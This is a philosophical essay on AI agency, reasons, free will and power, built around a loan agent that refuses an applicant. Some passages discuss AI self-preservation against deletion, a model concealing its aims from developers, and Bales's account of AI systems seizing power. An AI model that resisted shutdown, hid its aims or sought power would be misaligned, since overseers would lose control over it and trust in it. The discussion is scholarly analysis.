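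On this account, Dana's agent has beliefs and desires if people can predict its decisions well by assuming that it believes what is in the files and wants to lend to people who will repay. An experienced loan officer could probably predict many of its decisions this way. But the predictions would fail if the agent refused Dana when she wrote "self-employed" and approved her when she wrote "freelance". *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024) mentions a worry of this kind, that language models may give inconsistent answers to different users and prompts. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler 2025) argues that existing AI systems lack mental states both on interpretive views like Dennett's and on views that require internal representations. This objection is not about consciousness, which Semler thinks even a moral agent could lack.

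We can also predict a thermostat's behaviour in this way, by saying that it will turn on the heating because it "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees and "believes" that the room is colder. Dennett accepted this and treated the thermostat as a very simple intentional system. Anyone who thinks that thermostats have no beliefs will conclude that a system can be predictable in this way without having beliefs.

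List offers a way to keep Dennett's method without this result. We can treat success in predicting a system as evidence that it is an agent, rather than as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't make them able to. This also makes room for the worry about imitation. If predictability is all there is to having beliefs, a good enough imitation of a believer is a believer. But if predictability is only evidence, other evidence can outweigh it, including evidence about what goes on inside the system.

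### Explaining decisions by reasons

Zerilli applies Dennett's idea to neural networks that classify people, such as one that uses 80 facts about each prisoner to score their risk of reoffending. The facts about a particular prisoner supply some of the network's "beliefs". Others are generalisations learned in training, such as "an offender over 21 whose offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness is high-risk". Someone who knew that the network worked by a few rules like this could predict that it would rate a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 as low-risk. Zerilli claims only that something plays the same role in interpreting the network as beliefs play in interpreting people, not that the network literally has beliefs.

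Zerilli is mainly interested in what people need to judge a decision. When a council bans tall buildings, we ask which considerations persuaded the councillors rather than asking for scans of their brains. Zerilli thinks that a similar explanation of a network's decision is often good enough, if it is brief and lets us predict the network's other decisions. In one well-known case, a network told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. The explanation "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" is enough for us to dismiss the classification as unjustified.

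However, an explanation can predict a system's outputs accurately without identifying what the system acted on. Zerilli discusses a risk model that is given a prisoner's age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, but not race itself. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores well. He grants that it would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it would still be valuable because it would capture a real pattern. An auditor looking for discrimination might agree. But the model would not have acted on race, so an explanation can pass Zerilli's test without giving the model's motivating reason.

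Something similar could happen to Dana. Suppose the agent penalises anyone who leaves the employer's name blank. Most of these applicants are freelancers with irregular incomes, so "income too irregular" would predict its refusals well. To tell the two explanations apart, the bank would have to test the agent on a freelancer with a steady income.

Zerilli also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have ulterior motives, so we can take explanations of their decisions at face value. This assumption is reasonable for a classifier but riskier for language models. *Against Coercion* cites experiments in which a model concealed its aims from its developers.

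Schmidt and colleagues observe that we use AI systems because they work so well for us, and argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons and reasoning. One way to reach this conclusion from the observation is to ask why a system works well. If most of the people the loan agent approves repay, this would be a remarkable coincidence unless its decisions depended on things that bear on repayment. So when we say that it refused Dana because her income was irregular, we may be citing something that both counts in favour of the refusal and made a difference to it.

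A pocket calculator also works well, but nobody thinks it has reasons for giving 56 as the product of 7 and 8. A defender of the argument could answer that the loan agent, unlike a calculator, has to weigh conflicting considerations, such as an irregular income and a clean payment record. Graff would object that repayment matters to the bank and not to the agent, though it may not matter to a human loan officer either.

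In earlier work, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argued that explanations by reasons would especially suit a person who has the final say over a decision and disagrees with an AI system's recommendation. A manager reviewing refusals at Dana's bank, for example, could compare the agent's reasons with her own, which she could hardly do with a list of network weights. This explains why we would like AI systems to have reasons that we can know, but it doesn't show that explanations citing such reasons are true.

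### Choice, control and corporations

List's own question is whether AI systems can have free will. He thinks they can if they meet three conditions, which together go beyond what is needed for acting for a reason:

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
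- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Causal control has two requirements. Without the mental state, the agent would not have performed the action, and with the same state in similar circumstances, it would perform the action again. If the relevant state is the agent's belief that Dana's income is irregular, causal control requires that the agent would not have refused her without this belief, and would refuse her again with it in similar circumstances. If the software drew tokens at random, some runs on Dana's file would not end in refusal, so the agent would meet the second requirement only roughly. If the software always took the most probable token, the agent could meet it in full. The agent would therefore have more control when its behaviour was more predictable. List would welcome this result, since his friends can predict that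 he will order a non-alcoholic drink and he still chooses it.

List argues that a system running on a deterministic algorithm can still have alternatives, because what is possible depends on how finely we describe the system. Only one output can follow from the exact state of every logic gate. But if we describe only what the agent believes and wants, both approval and refusal may be possible, and we explain choices at this level. He thinks the same is true of people, whose brains may also be deterministic.

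*Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025) contains a reason for doubt.

A two-way power is one that its holder can either exercise or not, as a person who can raise her arm can also leave it down. A fragile glass has no such power over breaking, because it breaks whenever something hits it hard enough. *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* suggests that current AI systems plausibly lack two-way powers too. List's point about levels of description does not fully answer this, because a rough description of the glass and the blow also leaves open whether the glass will break. The difference between a choice and a breakage must therefore be that we can explain the system's behavior, but not the glass's, in terms of beliefs and goals.

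List argues that we should see a system as choosing only if this explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do. This excludes thermostats, which have a simple mechanical explanation. He also excludes chess computers, arguing that a fixed rule determines the computer's next move from each board position. This is surprising, since the chess computer was Dennett's best example. List concedes in a note that we may not be able to state the rule without mentioning the computer's objective, in which case the explanation still refers to goals.

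Nobody can explain the loan agent's decisions by tracing its weights, so for now an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals may be the best available. But that explanation must also help us understand the decisions, however hard they are to explain in other ways. The weather is also too complex to trace in full, and attributing goals to a storm doesn't help explain it. It would also be strange if the agent stopped having reasons once researchers learned to read its network. List can avoid this by treating the difficulty of other explanations only as evidence of agency, but then it is rather weak evidence.

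Another objection is that AI systems act only when someone prompts them. Sven Nyholm concludes that we should see what they do as a collaboration in which people initiate, supervise and manage the machine's agency. List compares such systems to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. By this comparison, Dana's agent would be dormant between applications.

List's last argument is a comparison with corporations. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit. Kendy Hess argues that corporations act from their own motives and respond to reasons through their own mechanisms, rather than being puppets of the people in them. Dana's bank could be such an agent if, for instance, its lending policy resulted from a series of committee votes and matched no member's view. The bank and its software might then refuse her for the same reason, much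 as a bank and its loan officer can.

The comparison with corporations is good evidence that an agent need not be a living organism. It is weaker evidence that software can be an agent, because a corporation consists of people who can already recognise reasons, and a language model has no such members. List can reply with Dennett's observation that people consist of cells, none of which recognises anything. But that reply relies on a comparison with brains and no longer needs the one with corporations.

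### Giving and asking for reasons

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars used "the space of reasons" for the setting in which we treat what people say and do as something they can justify and others can challenge. In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) argues that an AI system can be in this space if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons, and that the extreme complexity of neural networks doesn't prevent this. Marchettoni bases the argument on Brandom's work. Sparrow and Flenady also base their argument on Brandom, but they conclude that only a moral agent can give reasons.

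To play this game, Dana's agent would have to do more than send her one line. It would have to answer if she asked why an irregular income matters, ask her for any bank statements it was missing, and, if these showed that her income was steady, withdraw its objection and reconsider the loan. Many language models can hold a conversation like this. But the agent can't play if the bank sends refusals from an address that accepts no replies, however capable the model is.

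*Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* takes the opposite view, that a model's outputs only simulate assertions. It calls them "degenerate speech acts" and, like Fenoglio, holds that current models lack a normative status that behaviour, however sophisticated, cannot supply.

The disagreement is partly about whether giving reasons is more like playing chess or getting married. A computer that makes legal moves in a game of chess is playing chess, and it would be odd to say that it only simulates playing. But an actor who says wedding vows on stage doesn't get married, however convincingly he says them. Marchettoni's argument works only if giving reasons is like playing chess, while his critics think it is more like getting married. Brandom's account supports the critics on assertion, but acting on a reason doesn't depend on anyone's recognition, so chess is the better comparison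 for action.

### A profile of the loan agent

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks that a single yes-or-no question about agency hides too much. He proposes five dimensions, on which one system can score higher than another in some respects and lower in others. Only the last of them, which he calls intentionality, is the ability to act for reasons. (He uses the word for intentional action, not for meaning.) Applied to Dana's agent, his criteria give roughly this profile:

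| Dimension | What a high score takes | The loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Choosing actions by the expected value of their outcomes | At least minimal: it pursues the goal of lending to people who will repay |
| Autonomy | Starting to act unprompted, learning about the world and developing new goals | Low: it starts when an application arrives, and its weights stay fixed |
| Efficacy | Acting on the physical world without human help or monitoring | Fairly high: it records decisions and sends letters that no employee checks |
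| Planning | Making coherent plans over long periods, using learned links between means and ends | Low to moderate: it looks things up before it decides, but each file is a short task |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on one's reasons so as to endorse or revise them | Open |

Dung assigns no efficacy to language models without tools, because they only produce text for people to act on. The loan agent scores higher because the bank has connected it to tools.

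Even simple systems can have minimal goal-directedness. Following Dennett, Dung counts bacteria and chess engines as having goals, but not tables or pocket calculators, which don't seek out or maintain any state. A thermostat seems to qualify. A higher level of goal-directedness requires the system to represent how good each outcome would be and which actions lead to which outcomes, and to combine the two. A system that works by habit has learned only which actions tend to work well. If the bank stopped worrying about defaults and wanted more freelance customers, a habit-based system would keep refusing freelancers until someone retrained it. The loan agent would probably change as soon as the bank rewrote the agent's instructions. This is some evidence of the higher level, though following new instructions could also be a habit.

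The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement-learning systems already act for reasons if they contain a model of what their actions will lead to. These systems represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts, which he thinks is enough. Dung disagrees, arguing that a reason has to belong to the agent as a whole. When you catch a ball, your brain calculates how to move your hand, but you can't reflect on these calculations, and they aren't your reasons for anything.

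He therefore proposes two conditions that he takes to be jointly sufficient. First, the system must have beliefs, meaning structured states that it can combine with one another and with different goals, and that it adjusts to new evidence. Second, it must be able to consider its reasons *as* reasons, and to endorse or reject them. To meet the first condition, the agent should be able to use the information that Dana's income is irregular for more than refusing her. If the bank's goal were to help freelancers, the same information should lead the agent to offer her flexible repayments. To meet the second, the agent should be able to judge that an irregular income is a poor reason to refuse someone with her payment record, and so change its decision.

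A language model can easily write a paragraph of this sort of reflection. The worry is that it may only be imitating such paragraphs, and that what it writes has no effect on its decision. Experimenters can look for an effect, but finding one would not convince someone who thinks reflection has to be conscious. Dung assumes that it doesn't, and admits that this is controversial. He also leaves open whether his conditions are necessary. If they were, small children who can't yet think about their reasons would not act for reasons.

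### Keeping to a norm under pressure

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, aims to test whether a system is committed to a norm without first finding beliefs inside it. He doubts that anyone will find such beliefs soon, since methods for identifying beliefs from a model's internal states have failed to generalise even to simple changes such as negation. Commitments matter here because they supply reasons. For example, someone committed to avoiding animal products has a reason to decline cheese.

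A commitment is more than a tendency to do the right thing. A committed person can fail, but she accepts criticism when she does and tries to do better. Fleig-Goldstein's behavioural substitute for this is what he calls meta-reflection, the capacity to go on doing as well as one can when one's limitations change. In symbols, let Σ(C) be the set of strategies available to a system under constraints C, such as limits on its memory or time, and let V(s) measure how well strategy s achieves a given goal in a given environment. The system is *resource-rational* if its strategy s is the best one available:

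V(s) = max V(t), for t in Σ(C)

An experimenter then changes the constraints from C to C′. The system shows meta-reflection if the strategy it now uses, s′, is the best in Σ(C′). A chess program with a rule of thumb suited to looking five moves ahead fails this test if it keeps the same rule once it can look fifty moves ahead.

Hardly any commitment holds under every possible change in circumstances, and its limits show how strong it is. A vegan who eats meat only when she is very hungry is more committed than one who also eats it to avoid offending a host, because she gives way in only some of the conditions in which the other does. If one vegan gave way only to hunger and another only to politeness, neither would count as more committed.

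The test can also distinguish a weak commitment to a norm from a strong commitment to a norm with exceptions. Two people would both eat meat if they were starving on an island, but only one of them thinks it would be wrong. Training in self-control might change what that person would do, but it would make no difference to the other, whose norm allows eating meat in that situation.

Suppose the bank tells its agent to ignore applicants' nationality. To test whether the agent is committed to this rule, the bank could cut off its access to credit records, so that it would be tempted to use nationality instead. A committed agent would look for another way to do its job, perhaps by asking Dana for more bank statements. The bank could also add a forged message to the file saying that the bank had suspended the rule, and see whether the agent still ignored nationality.

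Fleig-Goldstein thinks that language models already have genuine but limited commitments. In his main example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, would often agree that 3 + 3 is 7 if a user insisted, whereas GPT-4 held to 6. He takes this to show that GPT-4 gave up a general strategy of deferring to the user in order to stick to the truth. It could equally show that GPT-4 had a stronger disposition to get sums right. One way to test these explanations would be to put a single model under many kinds of pressure and see whether it changed its strategy to suit each one. Fleig-Goldstein also describes failures, such as image generators that apologised for drawing an elephant in a room that was supposed to have none, and then drew another.

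Fleig-Goldstein thinks we should repair a faulty thermostat rather than blame it, but it isn't clear that his test excludes thermostats. If someone fits a weaker boiler, the thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees by running the boiler for longer. He allows that extra effort can be a sign of meta-reflection, as when a duck paddles harder to keep its speed against a current. So a heating system seems to have a very weak commitment to 20 degrees. He could insist that running the boiler for longer is part of one fixed strategy, but then he needs a principled way to count strategies. Resilience also doesn't show that a system regards its failures as failures. He warns against reading guilt into a dog's "guilty look", which studies have found in dogs that did nothing wrong but expected a scolding.

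### Emergent and full agents

In *Against Coercion*, Maria Sekatskaya distinguishes two grades of agency. Current reasoning models count as emergent agents if they are weakly reasons-responsive and act to preserve themselves. She predicts that future models which also have continuity over time and a stable personality will be full agents capable of free intentional action.

She is a functionalist, and answers the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots" by distinguishing what training rewards from the mechanism it produces. She argues that if the most efficient way to predict text is to build a model of the world that includes concepts such as honesty and risk, a network that has built one understands those concepts in the functional sense. She cites research on networks' internal states as evidence that some have done so, including the discovery of an internal workspace that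 they use before writing.

She also argues that developers already treat their models as agents in practice. Engineers make a lift safe by building it so that it can't fall, so it doesn't have to understand any rules. A language model, however, receives many of its safety rules as instructions, which it has to interpret before it can follow them. Dana's agent has to interpret the bank's lending policy in the same way, because nobody has fixed in advance what "likely to repay" implies for a carpenter with ten good years and an uneven spring. An ordinary program also reads settings from a file, but its programmers have already decided what each setting does.

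The condition about self-preservation is harder to justify. It matters to her wider argument because a threat to delete a system can influence it only if the system acts to avoid deletion. But a parent who dies saving a child acts for a reason, and a loan agent that never resisted being switched off could still respond to the facts in Dana's file. A model trained on many stories about machines resisting shutdown might also resist only in imitation of them. A functionalist would ask whether the model's states guide its behaviour across many situations or only fit the current story.

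To have full agency, most systems like Dana's agent would have to be changed so that they treat their past decisions as their own and apply the same standards from month to month. Even if the agent had stored records, it would be unclear whether it was still the same agent after the bank replaced the underlying model. But a person with severe amnesia can still open a window because the room is stuffy, so these conditions seem more relevant to whether we could hold the agent to its decisions than to whether it had a reason for refusing Dana.

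## When a system itself exercises power

Dana's agent may have had power over her even if it had no reason for refusing her. Under Lazar's test in *Automatic Authorities*, one party very likely has power over another if the first can substantially affect the second, could do otherwise and is not under the effective control of some other agent.

There may be other ways to have power. A general who follows a president's orders exactly is under the president's control but still has power over the soldiers. Lazar also reserves power over people for agents, and uses other terms for the effects of things like economic systems. But in *Lecture I*, Lazar (2024) requires only that an agent represent its surroundings and act on them to achieve a set of goals.

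### Set rules and learned behaviour

Lazar thinks a system that only applies rules someone wrote may be a mere tool, and that the people who put it in place have the power. But if a system learned its behaviour, and works at a speed and scale that its makers and users cannot effectively control, then perhaps the system itself has power. The bank's spreadsheet is clearly a tool. It refuses anyone whose income varies by more than 30 per cent, so whoever chose that figure decided what would happen to people like Dana, whereas nobody chose a figure for the agent.

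Learning itself probably doesn't make the difference, though. If the bank tested a learned model thoroughly and found that it always applied the 30 per cent rule, the bank would control the model as well as it controls the spreadsheet. And a hand-written program with a million interacting rules could surprise its programmers. Learning matters because it is a common way for people to lose control of what a system does.

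Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems with power over their users. A chatbot that refuses a request removes one of the user's options, and he cites research in which politically opinionated language models shifted the views of people who wrote with them. But the companies also exercise power through their chatbots, so he needs to show that some of this power belongs to the models. His argument in *Lecture I* relies on a training method in which one copy of a model writes two answers to each of many prompts and another copy ranks them against written principles. The rankings then serve as the reward signal for reinforcement learning.

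Anthropic took some of Claude's original principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from Apple's terms of service. Many overlapped, some conflicted, and none took priority over the others. Claude therefore did much of the interpreting, and Lazar concludes that it partly determines the norms its users have to live with.

This is good evidence that the model has discretion, but weaker evidence that it is outside the company's control. The company chooses the principles, tests the result and repeats the training until it is satisfied. It can predict fairly well how the model will respond to someone who asks how to make a bomb, but much less well what the model will tell someone who asks whether to forgive a brother. Lazar's claim is more plausible in cases like the second.

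*Lecture I* says in a note that a person's social relations with a bot still reduce to relations with the people who designed or deployed it, though generative AI may change this. The note is hard to reconcile with the claim that a chatbot already has power of its own, because Lazar thinks that having power over someone is a social relation.

### How much the refusal affects Dana

Lazar measures power by its degree, its scope and its concentration. The degree of the agent's power over Dana depends on her alternatives. If another bank would lend to her next week, the refusal does her little harm, but if most banks use the same model, she may not get the van at all. The scope is narrow, since the agent affects only her borrowing. The concentration is high, because one system decides thousands of applications, whereas a human officer with the same authority over each applicant would decide far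 fewer.

The agent can affect Dana only because the bank connected it to the systems that record decisions. That doesn't show the agent lacks power, since a human officer's signature also counts only because the bank says so.

### Whether the agent could have approved her

"Could have done otherwise" might mean that a different outcome was possible with everything in the machine exactly as it was. On that reading, the agent could have approved Dana only if the software drew tokens at random. But it would be strange if the bank could give its agent power over her by raising the temperature setting.

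Suppose the bank allocated loans by drawing names from an urn. The draw would substantially affect Dana, it could have come out differently, and nobody would control it. Yet the bank would have power over her, because it chose to hold a lottery, and the urn would have none. So a random draw does not give a thing the ability that Lazar's test requires. Kokko makes a related objection to List's account of free will. If an agent's alternatives are open only in the sense that its psychology leaves the outcome undetermined, they may amount to randomness and a loss of the kind of control that Kokko connects with reasons-responsiveness.

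"Could have done otherwise" might instead mean that the agent would have approved Dana if her income had been steady. A deterministic program can pass this test, but so can the spreadsheet.

For List, whether an agent could have acted otherwise depends on the best explanation of what it did. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them against her preferences and picked one. If the best explanation of why Dana was refused a loan has this form, then approval was one of the agent's options, whatever was happening in the hardware. The choice need not have been close. Martin Luther allegedly said that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church, but List thinks he could have renounced it, though only by abandoning his values. Similarly, a loan officer who would never lend to a freelancer still has power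 over Dana.

List's reading requires belief-like and goal-like states, and it is controversial whether the agent has any. A less demanding reading may be enough for power. The agent meets it because the bank's instruction to lend to people who are likely to repay left Dana's case open, the software allowed the agent to record either decision, and the way the agent processed her file determined which one it recorded. The spreadsheet doesn't meet it because the bank's rule had already fixed the result, and the urn doesn't because the draw doesn't depend on what is in her file.

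### How much control is effective control

The bank probably knows roughly what share of freelancers the agent refuses, and it can change that share by rewriting the instructions. But it did not know that the agent would refuse Dana, and the letter went out before anyone could stop it. So the bank controlled its lending to freelancers in general but had little control over whether Dana got a loan. Both kinds of control are forms of power over her, but only control over the decision on her loan could plausibly be the agent's own power.

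Adding a human reviewer may not change this. Suppose a manager has to approve all 600 refusals in an eight-hour day. She has 48 seconds for each, which is enough to notice a blank form but not to work out whether Dana's income is really irregular. Her review gives the bank control over individual cases only if she has the time, information and authority to reach a different decision.

Control can also weaken without any change in the software. If the bank dismisses its loan officers, it can still switch the agent off, but then nobody can process applications. Switching it off becomes more disruptive each year.

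By contrast, a bank that could easily review its refusals but doesn't bother still has effective control, because control is an ability, and one can have an ability without using it. Otherwise companies could get rid of their power by being careless.

### Power on someone else's behalf

People often have power over others while acting for someone else, so the fact that the agent works for the bank doesn't show that whatever power it exercises is the bank's. Suppose a man leaves money in trust for his three grandchildren and lets the trustee decide how much each gets. He set the purpose, and she may not spend any of the money on herself, but she still has power over the grandchildren, and he is no longer alive to direct her. Similarly, a visa official applies a policy that she didn't write and may dislike, but an applicant with ambiguous papers depends on how she reads them.

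Lazar points out that go-betweens such as brokers, negotiators and bureaucracies have always had power over the people they connect. He thinks that algorithmic systems that do this work are always tools that some people use to exercise power over others, and that some of these systems also exercise power themselves.

So the bank and the agent can share power over Dana. The bank decides what kinds of loan to offer and on what terms, and the agent decides who gets one when the bank's policy doesn't settle the case. The company that trained the model also has some power, because its training affects how the agent judges an uneven income. The agent's power need not reduce the bank's, since a bank that can handle thousands of applications overnight has more power than before.

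*Digital Domination* (2025) also gives a mixed account of who holds power. It uses the republican idea of freedom, on which people are unfree if someone *can* interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. It attributes the capacity to interfere to the algorithms behind Facebook and TikTok, but says that their influence can serve their creators' discretion and interests. This account fits a news feed, which a company can adjust whenever it likes. In Dana's case, the bank has discretion over the policy, but nobody at the bank exercised discretion over her file.

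If power can be shared, the two views conflict much less. Both sides can agree that the bank exercised power over Dana, but they still disagree about whether *only* people and organisations did. Someone who thinks only they did could argue that the bank had effective control over her case, which will be true of only some banks. Or they could argue that software never has power, however little control anyone has over it, but then they would need to show a relevant difference between the agent and the trustee.

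### The case for calling it a tool

In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He thinks AI systems have none of these. People set the systems' purposes from outside, and the systems behave deterministically unless developers build in randomness, which is itself a design decision. When a system fails to serve its purpose, its manufacturer or operator modifies it, as one would a tool. Rehak concludes that talk of AI agency only diverts attention from the companies and authorities that program, buy and use these systems for their own ends.

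If agency requires consciousness and responsibility, Rehak may well be right that Dana's agent has none. But Lazar's test requires neither, so this doesn't settle who had power over her. The other points are open to challenge:

- **Outside purposes.** The trustee's purposes also come from outside, and a court could remove her if she failed to serve them.
- **Design decisions.** Whoever builds a random draw into a system decides that there will be a draw, not how it will come out. And when the software makes no draw, it still doesn't follow that any designer decided Dana's case.
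- **Internal representation.** List cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that encode coordinates in space and time. This doesn't prove that a model understands where Paris is, but it is evidence against the claim that such systems represent nothing.

Rehak's concern about responsibility is more persuasive. A bank that tells Dana "the system decided" leaves her with nobody to argue with, which is obviously in the bank's interest.

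In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) replied to earlier versions of this view. Johnson and Verdicchio had written in 2017 that the designers of computational artefacts control how those artefacts behave, and Leufer had called AI agency a myth that hides what people do. Chan and colleagues share the worry about responsibility but draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that if we assume AI systems cannot have agency, we will never recognise when we are giving up our own agency to them.

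They give four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** people give it a goal without specifying how to achieve it.
- **Directness of impact:** it affects the world with no person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions about the distant future.

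With a search engine, the user must choose and read the papers for a literature review, but a more agentic system needs only the topic. A factory robot may run for weeks without an operator and still have no agency in their sense, because it affects only the product it is making. Dana's agent has a vague goal and acts directly on applicants, but it does little long-term planning.

Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from malfunction. Rehak attributes surprising behaviour, such as crashes caused by high-frequency trading, to complex randomness or error. But the agent that refused Dana may have worked exactly as the bank hoped, even though nobody at the bank intended to refuse her.

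Chan and colleagues also don't think that a machine's agency excuses anyone. They compare AI systems to employees. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. So the two sides agree that people remain responsible, but disagree about which way of talking makes this easier to forget. Chan and colleagues overstate their case when they say "never", because a bank could, without ever using the word "agency", record how many refusals a person had time to check. But a bank that assumed owners always control their tools would have little reason to keep that record.

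### A fourth kind of actor

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose that policymakers treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They don't think this makes the systems persons, moral agents or conscious beings. They compare these systems to corporations, which courts came to treat as actors because people were already negotiating with, regulating and working around them.

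Under their criterion, something functions as an actor when others have to organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. They also require an actor to be a distinct entity with identifiable outputs. This excludes markets, which influence everyone but only emerge from what many actors do. The criterion seems to include some loan systems, and they list loan approvals among their examples.

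The criterion also seems to include traffic lights. Drivers organise their behaviour around them, treat red as calling for a response and cannot easily override it. A traffic light is a distinct object with three identifiable outputs, yet the power over drivers belongs to the city. The criterion measures how far people depend on a system, and people can depend heavily on something that another party entirely controls. Lazar's condition about effective control adds the missing distinction between people depending on a system and the system itself having control.

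Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could reply that, unlike an ordinary traffic light, the systems they have in mind are opaque even to their designers and hard to remove once an organisation has rebuilt its procedures around them. But opacity and dependence matter because they weaken control, so a regulator would do better to ask about control directly. The proposal is more useful as a reminder that a bank may itself have to work around a system it owns.

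### Seizing power and receiving it

In Dana's case, the bank gave the agent its job, and nothing suggests that the agent wanted power. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes several ways in which people might lose power as AI advances. A group of people might use AI systems to seize power, the world might become too complex for anyone to understand or steer, or AI systems might actively seize power themselves. If a banker used a thousand obedient agents to take over all the lending in a town, the townspeople would lose power to the banker, not to the agents. But the agents would gain power themselves if they began buying up rival banks on their own initiative and nobody could stop them.

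The usual argument for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues a goal has an incentive to acquire them. Bales observes that this is an argument about power *to* do things, which researchers have also tried to define mathematically. It doesn't follow that people would lose power. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, but the patients can do more too. For people to lose power, the systems would have to take resources that people need, or use their new abilities to control people or reshape the world people live in.

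Bales thinks that AI systems might want control over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. But weak systems couldn't get that control, and very strong ones might have little to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance. Trade might also be safer for them than force. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

Power over someone is not always bad. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. He uses "domination" for illegitimate power over others, and suggests that it matters whether the power could be used against their interests or without responding to them. The agent in Dana's case is not much like the coach, because it decides for the bank's benefit and cannot respond to anything she says if the bank gives her no way to reply. That would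 be a reason for the bank to let her appeal, whoever had the power.

### Whether power requires acting for reasons

Someone can exercise power without acting for a reason. Suppose a ruler has a button that sends people to prison and, like Quinn's man with the radio, he sometimes presses it without seeing anything good about doing so. He still exercises power over the people he imprisons.

Normally, though, this ruler can act for reasons, and perhaps only something that can do so can have power. The urn suggests that some capacity is necessary, since it affects people but can't take account of anything about them. But that capacity may only be taking account of someone's situation in pursuit of a goal, which is much less than most accounts of reasons demand. A recommender system that has learned which posts keep each person scrolling has this capacity. If it changes what people believe, and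 its owners can't foresee or control what it shows them, it has a good claim to power on Lazar's test. It need not treat anything as counting in favour of a post, as Graff requires for motivating reasons, or be able to consider its reasons *as* reasons, as Dung proposes.

Bales considers a similar challenge, that only something that "gives a damn" can have goals, and that giving a damn requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales gives this challenge some weight, but doubts that a system needs to give a damn to pursue goals in the sense that matters for gaining power. That seems right for Dana too, since her chances of buying the van don't depend on whether the agent cares about repayment.

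So a system can have power without having reasons if having reasons requires a normative attitude or the ability to reflect. On Butlin's less demanding account, which does not require reflection, many systems with power would also act for reasons, including some that most people would hesitate to call reasonable. Whichever account is right, the bank can find out who could have changed the outcome of Dana's application without first establishing whether the agent took her income to count against her.

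## Formal tests for agency, intention and power

Both the bank's spreadsheet and a system that refuses Dana in order to avoid a loss would approve her if her income were steady, so changing the facts in her file cannot distinguish them. Some computer scientists have proposed a test that keeps the file the same and changes the consequences of the decision instead. Their definitions do not mention consciousness or understanding, so people who disagree about minds can still agree on the result.

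### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does. The paper contrasts a firm, which would charge a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price, with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

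Suppose that borrowers like Dana have a 30 per cent chance of defaulting, that a default costs the bank 1,000, and that a repaid loan earns it 200. On average, granting such a loan is worth

0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 1,000 = 140 − 300 = −160

and refusing it is worth nothing, so the bank should refuse. Now a guarantor agrees to cover 90 per cent of the losses on all loans of this kind. A default then costs the bank only 100, and granting is worth

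0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 100 = 140 − 30 = +110

A fixed rule keeps refusing, while a system that tracks consequences switches to granting.

Kenton and colleagues are looking for a change in the policy itself, so the guarantor must cover the whole class of loans and not just appear as a name in Dana's file. A spreadsheet with the line "grant if there is a guarantor" would respond to the name, but only by applying the same policy to a different file.

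They represent such cases with a causal diagram. For the loan it is

D → X → U

where D is the decision, X is what becomes of the loan (never made, repaid or defaulted on) and U is the bank's gain. Each of these also has a *mechanism*, which fixes how it depends on whatever comes before it. The mechanism of D is the policy, the mechanism of X is the default rate, and the mechanism of U is the schedule of gains and losses. The test has four steps:

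1. Record the policy under the original terms. Here the system refuses people like Dana.
2. Change only the mechanism of U, by bringing in the guarantor, and let the system find out, either from experience or because someone tells it.
3. Record the policy again. If the system now grants these loans, draw an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D.
4. Disconnect the decision from its effects, for example by having a lottery settle which loans the bank makes, whatever the system records. Then repeat steps 2 and 3. If the guarantor no longer makes a difference, the system had been responding to what its decision would bring about.

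If the system passes, D is a decision, U is its goal and the system is an agent.

A similar experiment can show whether repayment is itself a goal or only a means to profit. If the default rate fell to 10 per cent, granting a loan would be worth 180 − 100 = 80, so a system that pursues profit should start lending. But if an insurer paid the bank a fixed sum for every application, whatever the outcome, the default rate would no longer affect profit, and a system that pursues only profit should stop responding to it. If the system still responded, repayment would be one of its goals.

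Dana's agent might well pass steps 1 to 3, but it could do so just because its training text associated the word "guarantor" with approvals. A better experiment would vary the share of losses, c, that the guarantor covers. Granting is then worth 140 − 300 × (1 − c), which is positive only when c is above about 53 per cent. A system that tracks consequences should refuse when the guarantor covers 50 per cent (−10) and grant at 60 per cent (+20), whereas one that reacts to the word would probably grant in both cases.

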